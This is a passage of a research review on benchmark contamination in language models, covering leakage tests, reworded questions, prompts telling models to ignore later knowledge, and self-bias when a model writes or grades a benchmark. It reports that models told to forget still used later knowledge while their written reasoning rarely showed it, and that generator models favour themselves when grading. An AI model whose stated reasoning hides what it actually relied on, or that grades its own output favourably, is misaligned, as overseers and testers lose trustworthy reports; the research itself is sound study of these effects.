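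Difficulty may also explain the mixed results in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Three models scored higher on competition problems from before their cutoffs than on later ones, with the largest gap, 14.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three scored higher on the earlier problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on some other competitions the pattern was mixed or reversed. The researchers suspect that differences in difficulty interact with leakage. The Olympiad is also the most famous of these competitions, so its problems probably have more solutions online.

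Comparing older and newer models on the same questions can't separate the effect of exposure from that of ability, because a newer model is usually both more exposed to the questions and more capable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, sorted models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. In a set of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no earlier model to serve as a clean comparison. In a larger set of 69, the few clean models were old and weak, and whether the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depended on how the calculation weighted the questions.

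### New text and old knowledge

The studies so far mostly treat an item as new if its source is new. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in fact-checking. They collected 901 English claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed between October and December 2025, and examined how much of the evidence six models already had.

To measure this, they first had each model write a fact-checking article about a claim without searching. GPT-4o mini then extracted the statements of evidence from the model's article and from the one by the human fact-checkers. A program paired the statements, using each one at most once, so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. The score for a claim is

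total similarity of the pairs / number of statements in the human article

If the human article has four statements and the best pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. A model that leaves out a statement gets nothing for it, and writing extra statements doesn't raise the score unless they match.

He and colleagues measured similarity with METEOR, which mainly compares wording, and two measures that compare embeddings. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if it scored at least 0.25 on METEOR and at least 0.6 on both embedding measures. The share of flagged claims ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B.

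One flagged claim, published on 22 November 2025, was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. Although the claim was new, a model could reject it by combining two older facts, that Trump was born in March 2006 and that the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. The age rule shows that he could not serve but doesn't prove that he made no announcement, though the human fact-checkers relied on it too.

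Other flagged claims were about much earlier events. One, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022, and the BBC reported it at the time, so the answer was probably in the training data. This is leakage in the ordinary sense. A model could instead work out the claim about Barron Trump from other facts in its training data, so removing copies of the claim would not help. He et al. count both cases as contamination, so their percentages are not estimates of how many answers leaked.

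### How reliable are the flags?

The thresholds are prone to error. He and colleagues chose 0.6 because it agreed best with two annotators' judgments of 180 of the claims. Even so, the two embedding measures agreed with the annotators on only 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. Requiring all three measures to pass should remove some false alarms but also exclude other claims that the model could answer.

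The threshold is also close to the average score. On the embedding measures, the new claims averaged 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for claims from October 2020 or earlier. The newer claims are therefore less familiar, which supports using recent material. But two articles on the same subject will share some content even if one writer knows nothing about the event. And with so many scores near 0.6, a slightly different threshold could greatly change how many exceed it.

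Two of the six models, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, have no published cutoff. Qwen3.5 had the most flagged claims, and He and colleagues suggest that its training data may run into late 2025. Among the four models with known cutoffs, the range is narrower, from 17.09% to 22.97%. GPT-5.2 has the lowest rate and the latest cutoff of the four, August 2025 (Krishnan and colleagues used September 2024 for the same model). GPT-4o mini has the highest rate, and its cutoff is two years before the claims. This pattern fits better with models answering from old knowledge than with models having seen the fact-checks, though it could also reflect how each model writes.

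### The effect on scores and rankings

He and colleagues then put each model into DEFAME, a fact-checking system that can search the web, and compared its results on flagged and unflagged claims. They used Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough evidence), so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Every model scored higher on its flagged claims, by between 2.22 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 11.34 points (Gemini 3.0 Flash). The differences for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were not statistically significant.

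All the claims come from the same three months and the same kinds of source, which avoids the main weakness of comparing periods. But a claim that a model can judge from general knowledge is probably also easier to check online. When searching, Qwen3.5 switched to a different aspect of the topic an average of 0.89 times for flagged claims and 1.24 times for the others. Its general knowledge may have guided the searches, or the evidence may have been easier to find. A better test would score each model on claims that only other models had flagged. If it still did better on those than on unflagged claims, the claims themselves would be easier.

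The best model also changed, from Gemini 3.0 Flash on flagged claims to GPT-5.2 on unflagged ones. But each model had its own set of flagged claims, so this ranking compares models on different questions. The top three models on unflagged claims were within 0.31 points of each other. He and colleagues made a fairer comparison with the 154 claims that no measure had flagged for any of the six models. On these, DeepSeek had the highest Macro-F1, 55.93%, but Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, 63.64%. Only 19 of the 154 claims were true, so a few mistakes on those 19 could change the Macro-F1 ranking.

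Forecasting questions gave a larger change. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before the models' cutoffs. The models' ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.532 (1 would mean the same order) with their ranking on 94 clean ones. Part of the change may come from the clean set's small size, and 46 of its questions were not in the original 208.

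Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the questions in four older benchmarks caused almost no change in the rankings of 47 public models. Rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Their explanation is that leakage changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. In a simulation, this difference had to reach about 16 percentage points before the ranking changed much.

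These findings are compatible. All 47 models could have learned from the same well-known benchmarks, but recent questions can fall before one model's cutoff and after another's, in which case leakage helps only some of the models.

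## Experiments that reword questions or tell models to forget

Test items from before and after a cutoff usually differ in more than their dates. Researchers can also study leakage by keeping the material fixed and changing the wording of the questions or the instructions to the model. Changing the wording helps explain why some studies, such as AntiLeakBench, find a drop in scores after the cutoff and others do not. Changing the instructions tests whether benchmarks need to use recent concepts, since telling a model to act as if it had never heard of recent events would be much easier.

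### Two kinds of question from the same papers

*Test of Time*, presented at the 2026 ACL conference, compares two kinds of question about the same documents. The researchers started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. Language models extracted theorems from the papers and turned the suitable ones into questions with a single numerical or algebraic answer. If a theorem gives the maximum of a function, for example, the question defines the function and asks for the maximum. The prompt required each question to take at least six steps of reasoning. The final set had 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

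Eight models answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers. On average, scores were 2.19 percentage points higher after the models' cutoffs than before them, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. Each model was compared in two subjects, and scores dropped in only two of the 16 comparisons, both in mathematics.

| Model | Change in mathematics score (points) | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
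|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.2 | 24.4% | 19.2% |
| o3-mini | −3.5 | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| o4-mini | +1.6 | 48.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.2 | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | +2.8 | 33.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.1 | 39.3% | 42.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | 19.2% | 23.3% |

The two drops are weak evidence of leakage. The cutoff of o3-mini is October 2023, so if the 856 mathematics questions are evenly spread over time, only about 200 come from before it. With so few, a drop of 3.5 points could easily be chance. The researchers also compared shorter periods, from two to five months on each side of the cutoff, and found no consistent drop.

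When they made cloze questions from the papers' abstracts instead, scores did fall after the cutoff. With a language model judging the answers, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points on one set of papers and 0.7 to 2.3 points on another.

The researchers also rewrote questions from Wikipedia and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems on which models had shown a clear drop in scores. For LiveCodeBench, o4-mini changed the names, setting and test values but kept the solution method and difficulty. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. *Test of Time* reports that this light rewriting removed the drop. Mistakes in the rewritten test cases would also shrink the gap by lowering scores in both periods, but only a great many mistakes would eliminate it.

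These effects are small, and differences in difficulty could account for some of them. Leakage would make scores on the later theorem questions fall, but they rose by 2.19 points, perhaps because the later theorems were a little easier. If so, the choice of papers can shift scores by about as much as the smaller cloze drops, and it could also hide a leakage effect of a point or two. The 16 comparisons also aren't independent, since all eight models answered the same questions and a few easy months would raise several scores together.

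Comparing the two kinds of question is more reliable than using either result alone, because a change in the papers should affect both, though not necessarily equally. Later abstracts contain newer terms and names, so their missing words are harder to guess even for a model that has seen none of the papers. A theorem in the same paper may be no harder to work out than an older one. Some of the drop on cloze questions could therefore come from changes in vocabulary.

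### Tracing answers to training documents

The researchers then looked for a mechanism using influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affects a model's answer. The direct method would be to train the model again without the document and see how the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for thousands of documents. An influence function approximates the result from the finished model:

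influence of document z = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

f is the logarithm of the model's probability of the correct answer, and ∇f shows how f responds to a slight change in each of the model's weights. L(z) is the model's error in predicting document z. Training on z moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error, hence the minus sign. The matrix G describes the curvature of the error, and dividing by it estimates how far the weights would move in each direction. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A high positive score means that more training on the document would make the correct answer more likely.

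The researchers used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model with seven billion weights whose developers publish its training data. For a model of this size, G would have seven billion rows and seven billion columns, so they approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers separately and builds each layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices. They estimated these matrices from 10,000 training documents.

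For each of 40 papers, the researchers compared a cloze question with a model-written one. The source paper ranked first among the training documents for 31 of the 40 cloze questions and 7 of the 40 model-written ones.

This is a large difference even for 40 papers, and it fits the idea that cloze questions depend much more on memory of one text. But a cloze question also repeats most of a sentence from the paper, and training on texts that share wording tends to change a model's weights in similar ways. The paper could therefore rank first even if the model hadn't learned enough from it to fill the gap. The analysis measures what would make the answer more likely, not whether the model gets it right. It also covers only one small model, which isn't among the eight in the main test.

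### Less recall, or a hidden signal?

Rewriting questions may stop a model from recalling leaked text. If so, generated questions give a fairer score, even on old material. But rewriting could also leave the benefit of leakage in place and remove only the drop in scores that testers use to detect it. The researchers warn that the lack of a drop does not rule out leakage.

The MuSR experiment with Olmo 3 shows that leakage can raise scores without causing a drop, because accuracy rose just as much on the half of the items that had not leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried exact copies and two other benchmarks, MBPP and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles). The gains below are in percentage points.

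| Training data | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | about 20 | about 20 |
| MuSR, reworded copies | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 2 | 7 |

Comparing items from before and after a cutoff reveals leakage only if it raises the two groups' scores by different amounts. On MuSR, both scores were about 20 points too high, with no difference between them, so a tester would find no drop and might call the benchmark clean. After training on reworded MBPP items, the model gained more on the half that had not leaked. Training on texts similar to MuSR items, but not duplicates of them, barely changed the model's accuracy, so familiarity with the subject alone doesn't explain the gains.

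The theorem questions in *Test of Time* were new, however, so only their source papers could have leaked. The Olmo experiments don't settle whether training on old papers also improves a model's answers about newer ones.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested rewriting more directly by contaminating models on purpose. They chose five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion weights, and kept only models that passed three tests for earlier leakage. They then trained each model on the benchmark items. In the mild version, they mixed the items with 20,000 other examples and went through the data once. In the intensive version, they used only the benchmark and went through it three times.

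They compared results question by question, using two measures:

fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the rewriting

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination

"The same result" means right both times or wrong both times. Sun and colleagues tried 20 rewriting methods. The table shows some of their averages under mild contamination for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

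| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Six kinds of edit combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question asking for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 |
| New question on basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Light rewording did little to counter contamination. Newly generated questions resisted it well, but the clean model's results changed on about a third of them, so they no longer tested quite the same thing. Heavier edits also introduced errors. One question asked at what age you can vote, and the rewritten version asked for the voting age in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

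A question also counts as resistant if it is so easy that a model answers it correctly both before and after contamination. The newly generated questions may have shown high resistance partly because they were easy.

The theorem questions in *Test of Time* are most like the newly generated questions here, so they may well reduce recall. The rewritten LiveCodeBench problems are closer to the questions reworded with synonyms, so it is surprising that the drop disappeared. Writing a program may depend more on the problem's exact wording than choosing among four answers does, or leakage may still give an advantage that no longer shows up as a drop. Training a clean model on the original problems and testing it on the rewritten ones would help decide between these explanations.

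Until someone does this, testers shouldn't take a steady score on generated questions as proof that a benchmark is clean. Adding cloze questions from the same documents is an easy extra check. If a model does much better on cloze questions from older documents than on those from newer ones, it has probably seen the older documents, regardless of its scores on the generated questions.

### Telling a model to forget

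If a model could ignore everything it learned after a chosen date, a tester could build a benchmark from any past event. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested this by telling models that their memory ends on a given date and that they have never learned anything later. On average across three models and two versions of the instruction, the models switched to the older answer for 82.5% of the questions about events and moved towards the older meaning for 70.0% of the words tested.

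The result for words is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers scored it. They counted a success whenever the model's definition moved even slightly closer to the old meaning relative to the new one, so a model that changed its wording at random would succeed about half the time.

The instruction worked much less well when the later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the next Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. The success rate on 689 such questions was 19.2%. Models trained to reason at length did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the instruction.

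A model that gives the older answer may still be using what it knows. For a benchmark, the model's score has to match the score it would get if it really lacked the knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 were meant to become known after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

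Li, Wang and colleagues measured forecasts by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups overall, 91% in business questions, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics. They suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. This is a problem for benchmark builders, because generators can also recall well-known events most reliably.

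When asked to reason step by step, the models still did better on the older questions, even though only 1% to 2% of their written reasoning mentioned anything from after the pretended date. A tester therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning. The remaining performance gap was larger for the three models trained to reason (0.086 with direct answers) than for the other six (0.064).

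Sometimes the violation was obvious. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 100% on the grounds that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified the membership. They did so in March 2023, after the model's knowledge was supposed to end.

The later questions may have been slightly harder. Human forecasters' predictions on Metaculus from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. That difference of 0.011 would explain about a sixth of the gap that remained after the instruction.

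The human scores don't correct for another difference between the groups, which is how far ahead the models had to predict. Every model had to pretend it was January 2023, but the earlier questions were settled within about 16 months of that date, and most of the later ones were settled two years or more after it. Even a model that had truly forgotten everything since 2022 would probably do worse on the later questions.

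A comparison between two models avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later cutoff than GPT-5.1, could have learned the answers to questions from the last three months of 2024. It scored 0.136 on them, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 compared with 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models were given the same questions and told to pretend it was the same date, so DeepSeek-V3.2's better score on the 2024 questions is good evidence that it still used some of the knowledge it was told to ignore, although this comes from only two models.

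One of the study's examples of real ignorance is doubtful. It concerns a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon that took effect in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff listed for the Gemini model that answered. Mistakes like this would make the measured gap too small, so they don't weaken the main conclusion.

### How often later knowledge shows

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to imagine an earlier date and counted the answers that contained later knowledge. For share prices and dated events, they first checked that a model knew the answer, then asked again with the pretended date. They counted a predicted share price as leaked if it missed the real one by less than 3% of the price on the pretended date. In two other tasks, models had to list notable research papers or facts about a Wikipedia topic without including anything later than the pretended date.

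The table shows the leakage rates when the prompt told the models not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price a year ahead | 7.2% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Date of an event a week ahead | 38.0% | 26.7% | 97.7% |
| Date of an event a year ahead | 3.5% | 1.9% | 71.7% |
| Facts about a Wikipedia topic | 10.2% | 20.8% | 14.0% |
| List of research papers | 86.1% | 80.5% | 77.3% |

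GPT-4o's low rate for share prices is misleading, because the model avoided the remembered prices by giving useless forecasts. The explicit instruction lowered the rate from 86.6%, but it also raised the average distance between the model's predictions and those of human analysts from $72 to $491, for shares that mostly cost a few hundred dollars or less. An instruction with this effect would ruin a test of forecasting skill.

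Leakage was higher when the event came soon after the pretended date, which is a serious problem for testing a model on a concept as if it had just appeared. Models that had memorized more of the answers tended to leak more. Asking a model to check its own answer and try again often helped. For events a week after the pretended date, Gemini's leakage rate was 97.4% with a prompt that only gave the date and 20.0% with self-checking. Self-checking did little for GPT-4o's lists of papers, where the rate was still 81%.

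Some of these rates partly reflect how Liu and colleagues worded the tasks. The questions about events asked for "the exact date" in the past tense, which implies that the event has already happened and encourages the model to drop the pretence. One example sets the pretended date as 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, which had happened two weeks earlier. The task about research papers asked for work from the same year as the pretended date, so a model had to know the month each paper appeared. The rates are better evidence that models often fail to keep to a pretended date than of how much later knowledge would raise a benchmark score.

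### Reminding the model of the date

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model write one sentence before it answers. In "self-recall", the sentence states the date at which the model's knowledge ends. In "question-recall", it gives relevant facts from before that date, with their years. They tested both on the three datasets from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, starting from one of that study's instructions.

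The table gives success rates with the original instruction and after adding self-recall followed by question-recall.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 68.1% → 80.3% | 64.7% → 74.3% | 80.7% → 78.8% |
| Word meanings | 68.5% → 68.8% | 66.8% → 71.1% | 66.6% → 68.3% |
| Indirect effects of later events | 39.0% → 58.6% | 50.5% → 66.4% | 61.6% → 70.2% |

The gains are largest for indirect effects, where the original instruction worked worst. They are small for word meanings, the test most similar to asking about a new concept. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's success rate on indirect effects from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads a model to bring up the later facts it is supposed to ignore.

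The success rates depend heavily on the test's format. With the same instruction, GPT-4o avoided the present-day answer to 14.4% of the indirect questions in the original study but 56.7% in the study by Asai and colleagues. The later study used four answer options instead of two, and kept only questions that all three models could answer correctly without the instruction. Either change could have affected the result. The difference between the studies is larger than any gain from the new prompts.

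They also built a test from 900 historical events, such as wars and battles, that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly. They asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, with a pretended cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The two recall steps raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "No", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. A fair test would also include events from before the pretended cutoff, to check that the model still answers "Yes" for those.

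Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts cannot guarantee that a model truly forgets. They measured whether a model chose the answer that fitted the date, but did not test whether it forecast as poorly as a model without the later knowledge. The prompts may therefore be useful for historical role-play, where the answer only has to fit the period, but they aren't a safe substitute for new concepts in a benchmark.

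Newer models may follow instructions to forget better than the ones in these studies. Testing this means comparing a model's score on material it is told to forget with its score on material it never learned, which requires questions from after its training cutoff.

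## How the generating model's biases and errors enter the benchmark

Telling a model to forget is unreliable, so testers still need real recent concepts and a generator that can supply them. The generator's weaknesses can enter the benchmark at every step. It may recall or retrieve only some kinds of event, get facts and dates wrong, write questions that suit its own abilities, put wrong answers in the key, and accept its own mistakes when it checks the questions and answers.

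Researchers have measured how scores change when questions favor the model that wrote them, answer keys are wrong or grading is biased, but they did this on general tasks, not on recent concepts. They also have good data on which events models know. So far they have only reasoned about, and not measured, how a benchmark's results change when the choice of events is skewed or the facts are false or misdated.

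### Which events the generator remembers or finds

A generator that works from memory can propose only the events it remembers. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2025) tested nine models on questions about notable events in 22 countries, taken from Wikipedia's yearly lists. For 12 of the countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. The gaps were nearly as large for events before 2023, which all nine models' training data should cover. On those events, accuracy tended to be higher for countries with larger economies (rank correlation 0.73). Asking in the national language made little difference for 10 of 16 countries, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea).

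A benchmark that takes its events from a published list instead of a model still has uneven coverage, because the list has gaps. TiEBe, which uses such lists, has 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom and 248 about Nigeria, although Nigeria has more than three times as many people.

Much of the difference between regions may be due to how much attention events received in English. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and compared the answers with traffic to each event's English Wikipedia page. A model counted as recognising an event if it could state a specific, correct fact that the question did not give away. The average recognition rate rose from 61% for the tenth of events with the least traffic to 95% for the tenth with the most. Peak traffic mattered much more than how long interest lasted. Among events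 with similar traffic, those in South and Southeast Asia had a rate about 7 points lower than those in English-speaking countries, and the other regions differed by less than 3 points. Events from 2023 had a rate 13 points lower than equally popular ones from 2021, which is consistent with models having limited knowledge of the last months before their cutoffs.

Both studies named the event and asked what the model knew about it. A model asked to come up with events itself would probably give a narrower selection, though neither study tried this. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of human and model-generated data, also found that models tended to miss minority perspectives.

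A benchmark built from memory will therefore lean towards events that were widely covered in English. This could favour models trained mostly on English news. It could also let older models guess answers, as in OKBench, because famous stories tend to have a long history to guess from. For example, the result of a US presidential election is easier to guess than that of a provincial election in Peru.

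A search tool lets the generator cover events it doesn't remember, but search results are skewed too. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) queried three search engines and four language models with web search about 1,901 events from April and May 2025. For users searching from the country concerned in its own language, 41.3% of the news outlets returned by the search engines were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the models.

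Kerche and colleagues also measured how often different answers relied on the same outlets. They calculated an effective number of outlets, which is one divided by the probability that two outlets, each picked at random from a different answer, are the same. For questions in English about a single country, all four models had a lower effective number than the search engines. For questions in the local language, the results were mixed, and Grok drew on more outlets than the search engines did. A generator that relies on few outlets can copy one newspaper's mistake into several questions. The researchers supplied the events, so the study shows a bias in the models' sources but not whether models would be biased in choosing events.

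One possible remedy is to set quotas for country, subject and fame before the generator starts work. Kerche and colleagues used a similar approach to choose their events. For each of nine countries, they took the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned events from GDELT, a database of world news coverage, after excluding events with fewer than five mentions. A person still needs to check the events that fill the quotas. One of the researchers read all 3,600 headlines and removed nearly half because the events did not properly belong to the country in question.

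### False and misdated facts

If the generator dates a concept too late, the item may have leaked into the training data of tested models with later cutoffs, giving them an advantage that can be mistaken for ability.

The harm from a false fact depends on the type of test. Suppose the generator writes that the two injections of Sputnik V are given four weeks apart, when the correct interval is three. If the question comes with the passage containing this mistake, a model can still show that it reads well by answering "four". If the benchmark tests whether models can find recent facts through search, a model that finds the correct interval loses a point, and a model that guesses "four" without searching gains one.

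Nobody seems to have measured how much the generating model's errors change a benchmark's rankings. The obvious protection is to check every fact and date against a source document.

### Questions written in the generator's own style

A generator can gain an advantage without making factual mistakes by writing questions that it handles better than other models do. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated this advantage from a model's favouritism when grading answers. The researchers, from Google and ETH Zurich, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, which have relatively little text online.

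Each model wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated them. The model that had written the texts then graded the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues turned the grades into ranks, with 1 the best, and calculated:

self-bias = a model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

The table gives averages over the four languages. A negative number means the model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. To isolate the effect of the texts, they replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations, and to isolate the effect of grading, they used texts written by people.

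| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models showed more self-bias when they both wrote the texts and graded than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more self-bias when they only graded. Only Claude's results clearly suggest compounding, though the results are not strictly comparable because they come from different texts. Grading was the larger source of bias for all three models.

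When a model both wrote the test texts and graded the translations, it ranked itself first on average. On Claude's benchmark, Claude had an average rank of 1.12, ahead of Gemini at 1.46 and GPT-4.1 at 1.51. On each of the other two benchmarks, Claude came last. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model may translate text in its own style more accurately and may also give higher grades to output that resembles its own.

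The formula probably overstates self-bias somewhat. A model ranks lower on its rivals' benchmarks partly because those benchmarks favour the rivals that created them, and the formula counts this as the model's own self-bias. Comparing only the two models that did not create a given benchmark avoids the problem. In these comparisons, Claude scored below Gemini on GPT-4.1's benchmark and slightly below GPT-4.1 on Gemini's, so its first place on its own benchmark still looks like self-bias.

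### Would more varied texts help?

Although the prompts asked for a range of subjects, lengths and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. Some of Gemini's texts also degenerated into repetition. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated one word dozens of times, then translated the passage as a normal sentence ending in "carrying out various other activities".

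Self-bias can't arise mainly because models are better at repairing their own faulty texts, the explanation Xu and colleagues suggest. Repetition affected 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, yet GPT-4.1 gained more from writing the texts. None of Claude's texts had repetition, yet Claude showed the strongest self-bias overall.

A model may also avoid writing texts that it cannot translate. When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts were easier for them to translate. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts was 2.73 with references and 8.49 without. A generator that writes a question and its answer together could similarly avoid questions that are hard for it. But dropping the references did not remove the self-bias, which grew on Bemba for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

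To test whether variety helps, Xu and colleagues took each model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara and selected the 50 most alike, a random 50 and the 50 most varied.

| Grader | Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate program | Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Separate program | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Separate program | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
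| The generator | Most alike | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The generator | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The generator | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The random sample is the fairest baseline because it is what a tester would get without selecting texts. Compared with it, choosing varied texts reduced the self-bias of Gemini and GPT-4.1 by a little under a fifth when the separate program graded the answers. When the generator graded them, choosing varied texts reduced Gemini's self-bias by about a quarter and made almost no difference for the other two models. Variety reduces bias in the texts, but letting the generator grade the answers leaves the larger part of the self-bias in place.

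The language of the texts made more difference. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most about 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chatbot questions modelled on the Chatbot Arena website. Each model wrote questions, all three models answered them, and the model that had written the questions graded the answers.

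| Language of the questions | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Self-bias in English and Korean was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself about equally in all three languages. The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero without making this exception. Writing the benchmark in English therefore reduces self-bias for some generators but not others.

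### Self-bias when there is an answer key

Many benchmarks of recent concepts have an answer key, so nobody has to grade the answers by judgment. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied self-bias in this setting, using multiple-choice tests that models had generated. Generated tests vary in difficulty, so they first compared each model with a group of reference models:

relative score = the model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

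self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%. On the human-written test, it scores 50%, and the reference models also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

In the first experiment, the same seven models served as generators, tested models and reference models. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The human-written benchmarks had probably leaked, since a statistical check found signs of contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and four for language understanding. Leakage makes the results for individual models unreliable, but not the averages, because the tested models are also the reference group and so their relative scores on the human-written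 test always average 1, however much some of them gain from leakage.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the sources of the self-bias by changing one part of the benchmark at a time. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite and answer the questions because people would have taken too long.

| Possible source | How they tested it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
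| Choice of subject | o3-mini rewords and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | The model writes the key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while wording had the smallest effect. The three effects must overlap, because they add up to more than the total self-bias.

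Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own keys more than with other models' keys on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and T the number of models. If each model writes its own key, the average expected accuracy exceeds the accuracy with keys from a randomly chosen model in the group by

(1 / 2T²) · Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of models and all answers. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models are equally likely to give each answer. The proof covers the average, so an individual model can still do better with another model's key. It also says nothing about whether the answers are true, which is why a high score against one's own key can be misleading.

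### How wrong keys create a false lead

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and that two models of equal ability take it, one of which generated the benchmark. Each answers 80% of the correctly keyed questions correctly, so each earns 72 points out of 100 from those questions.

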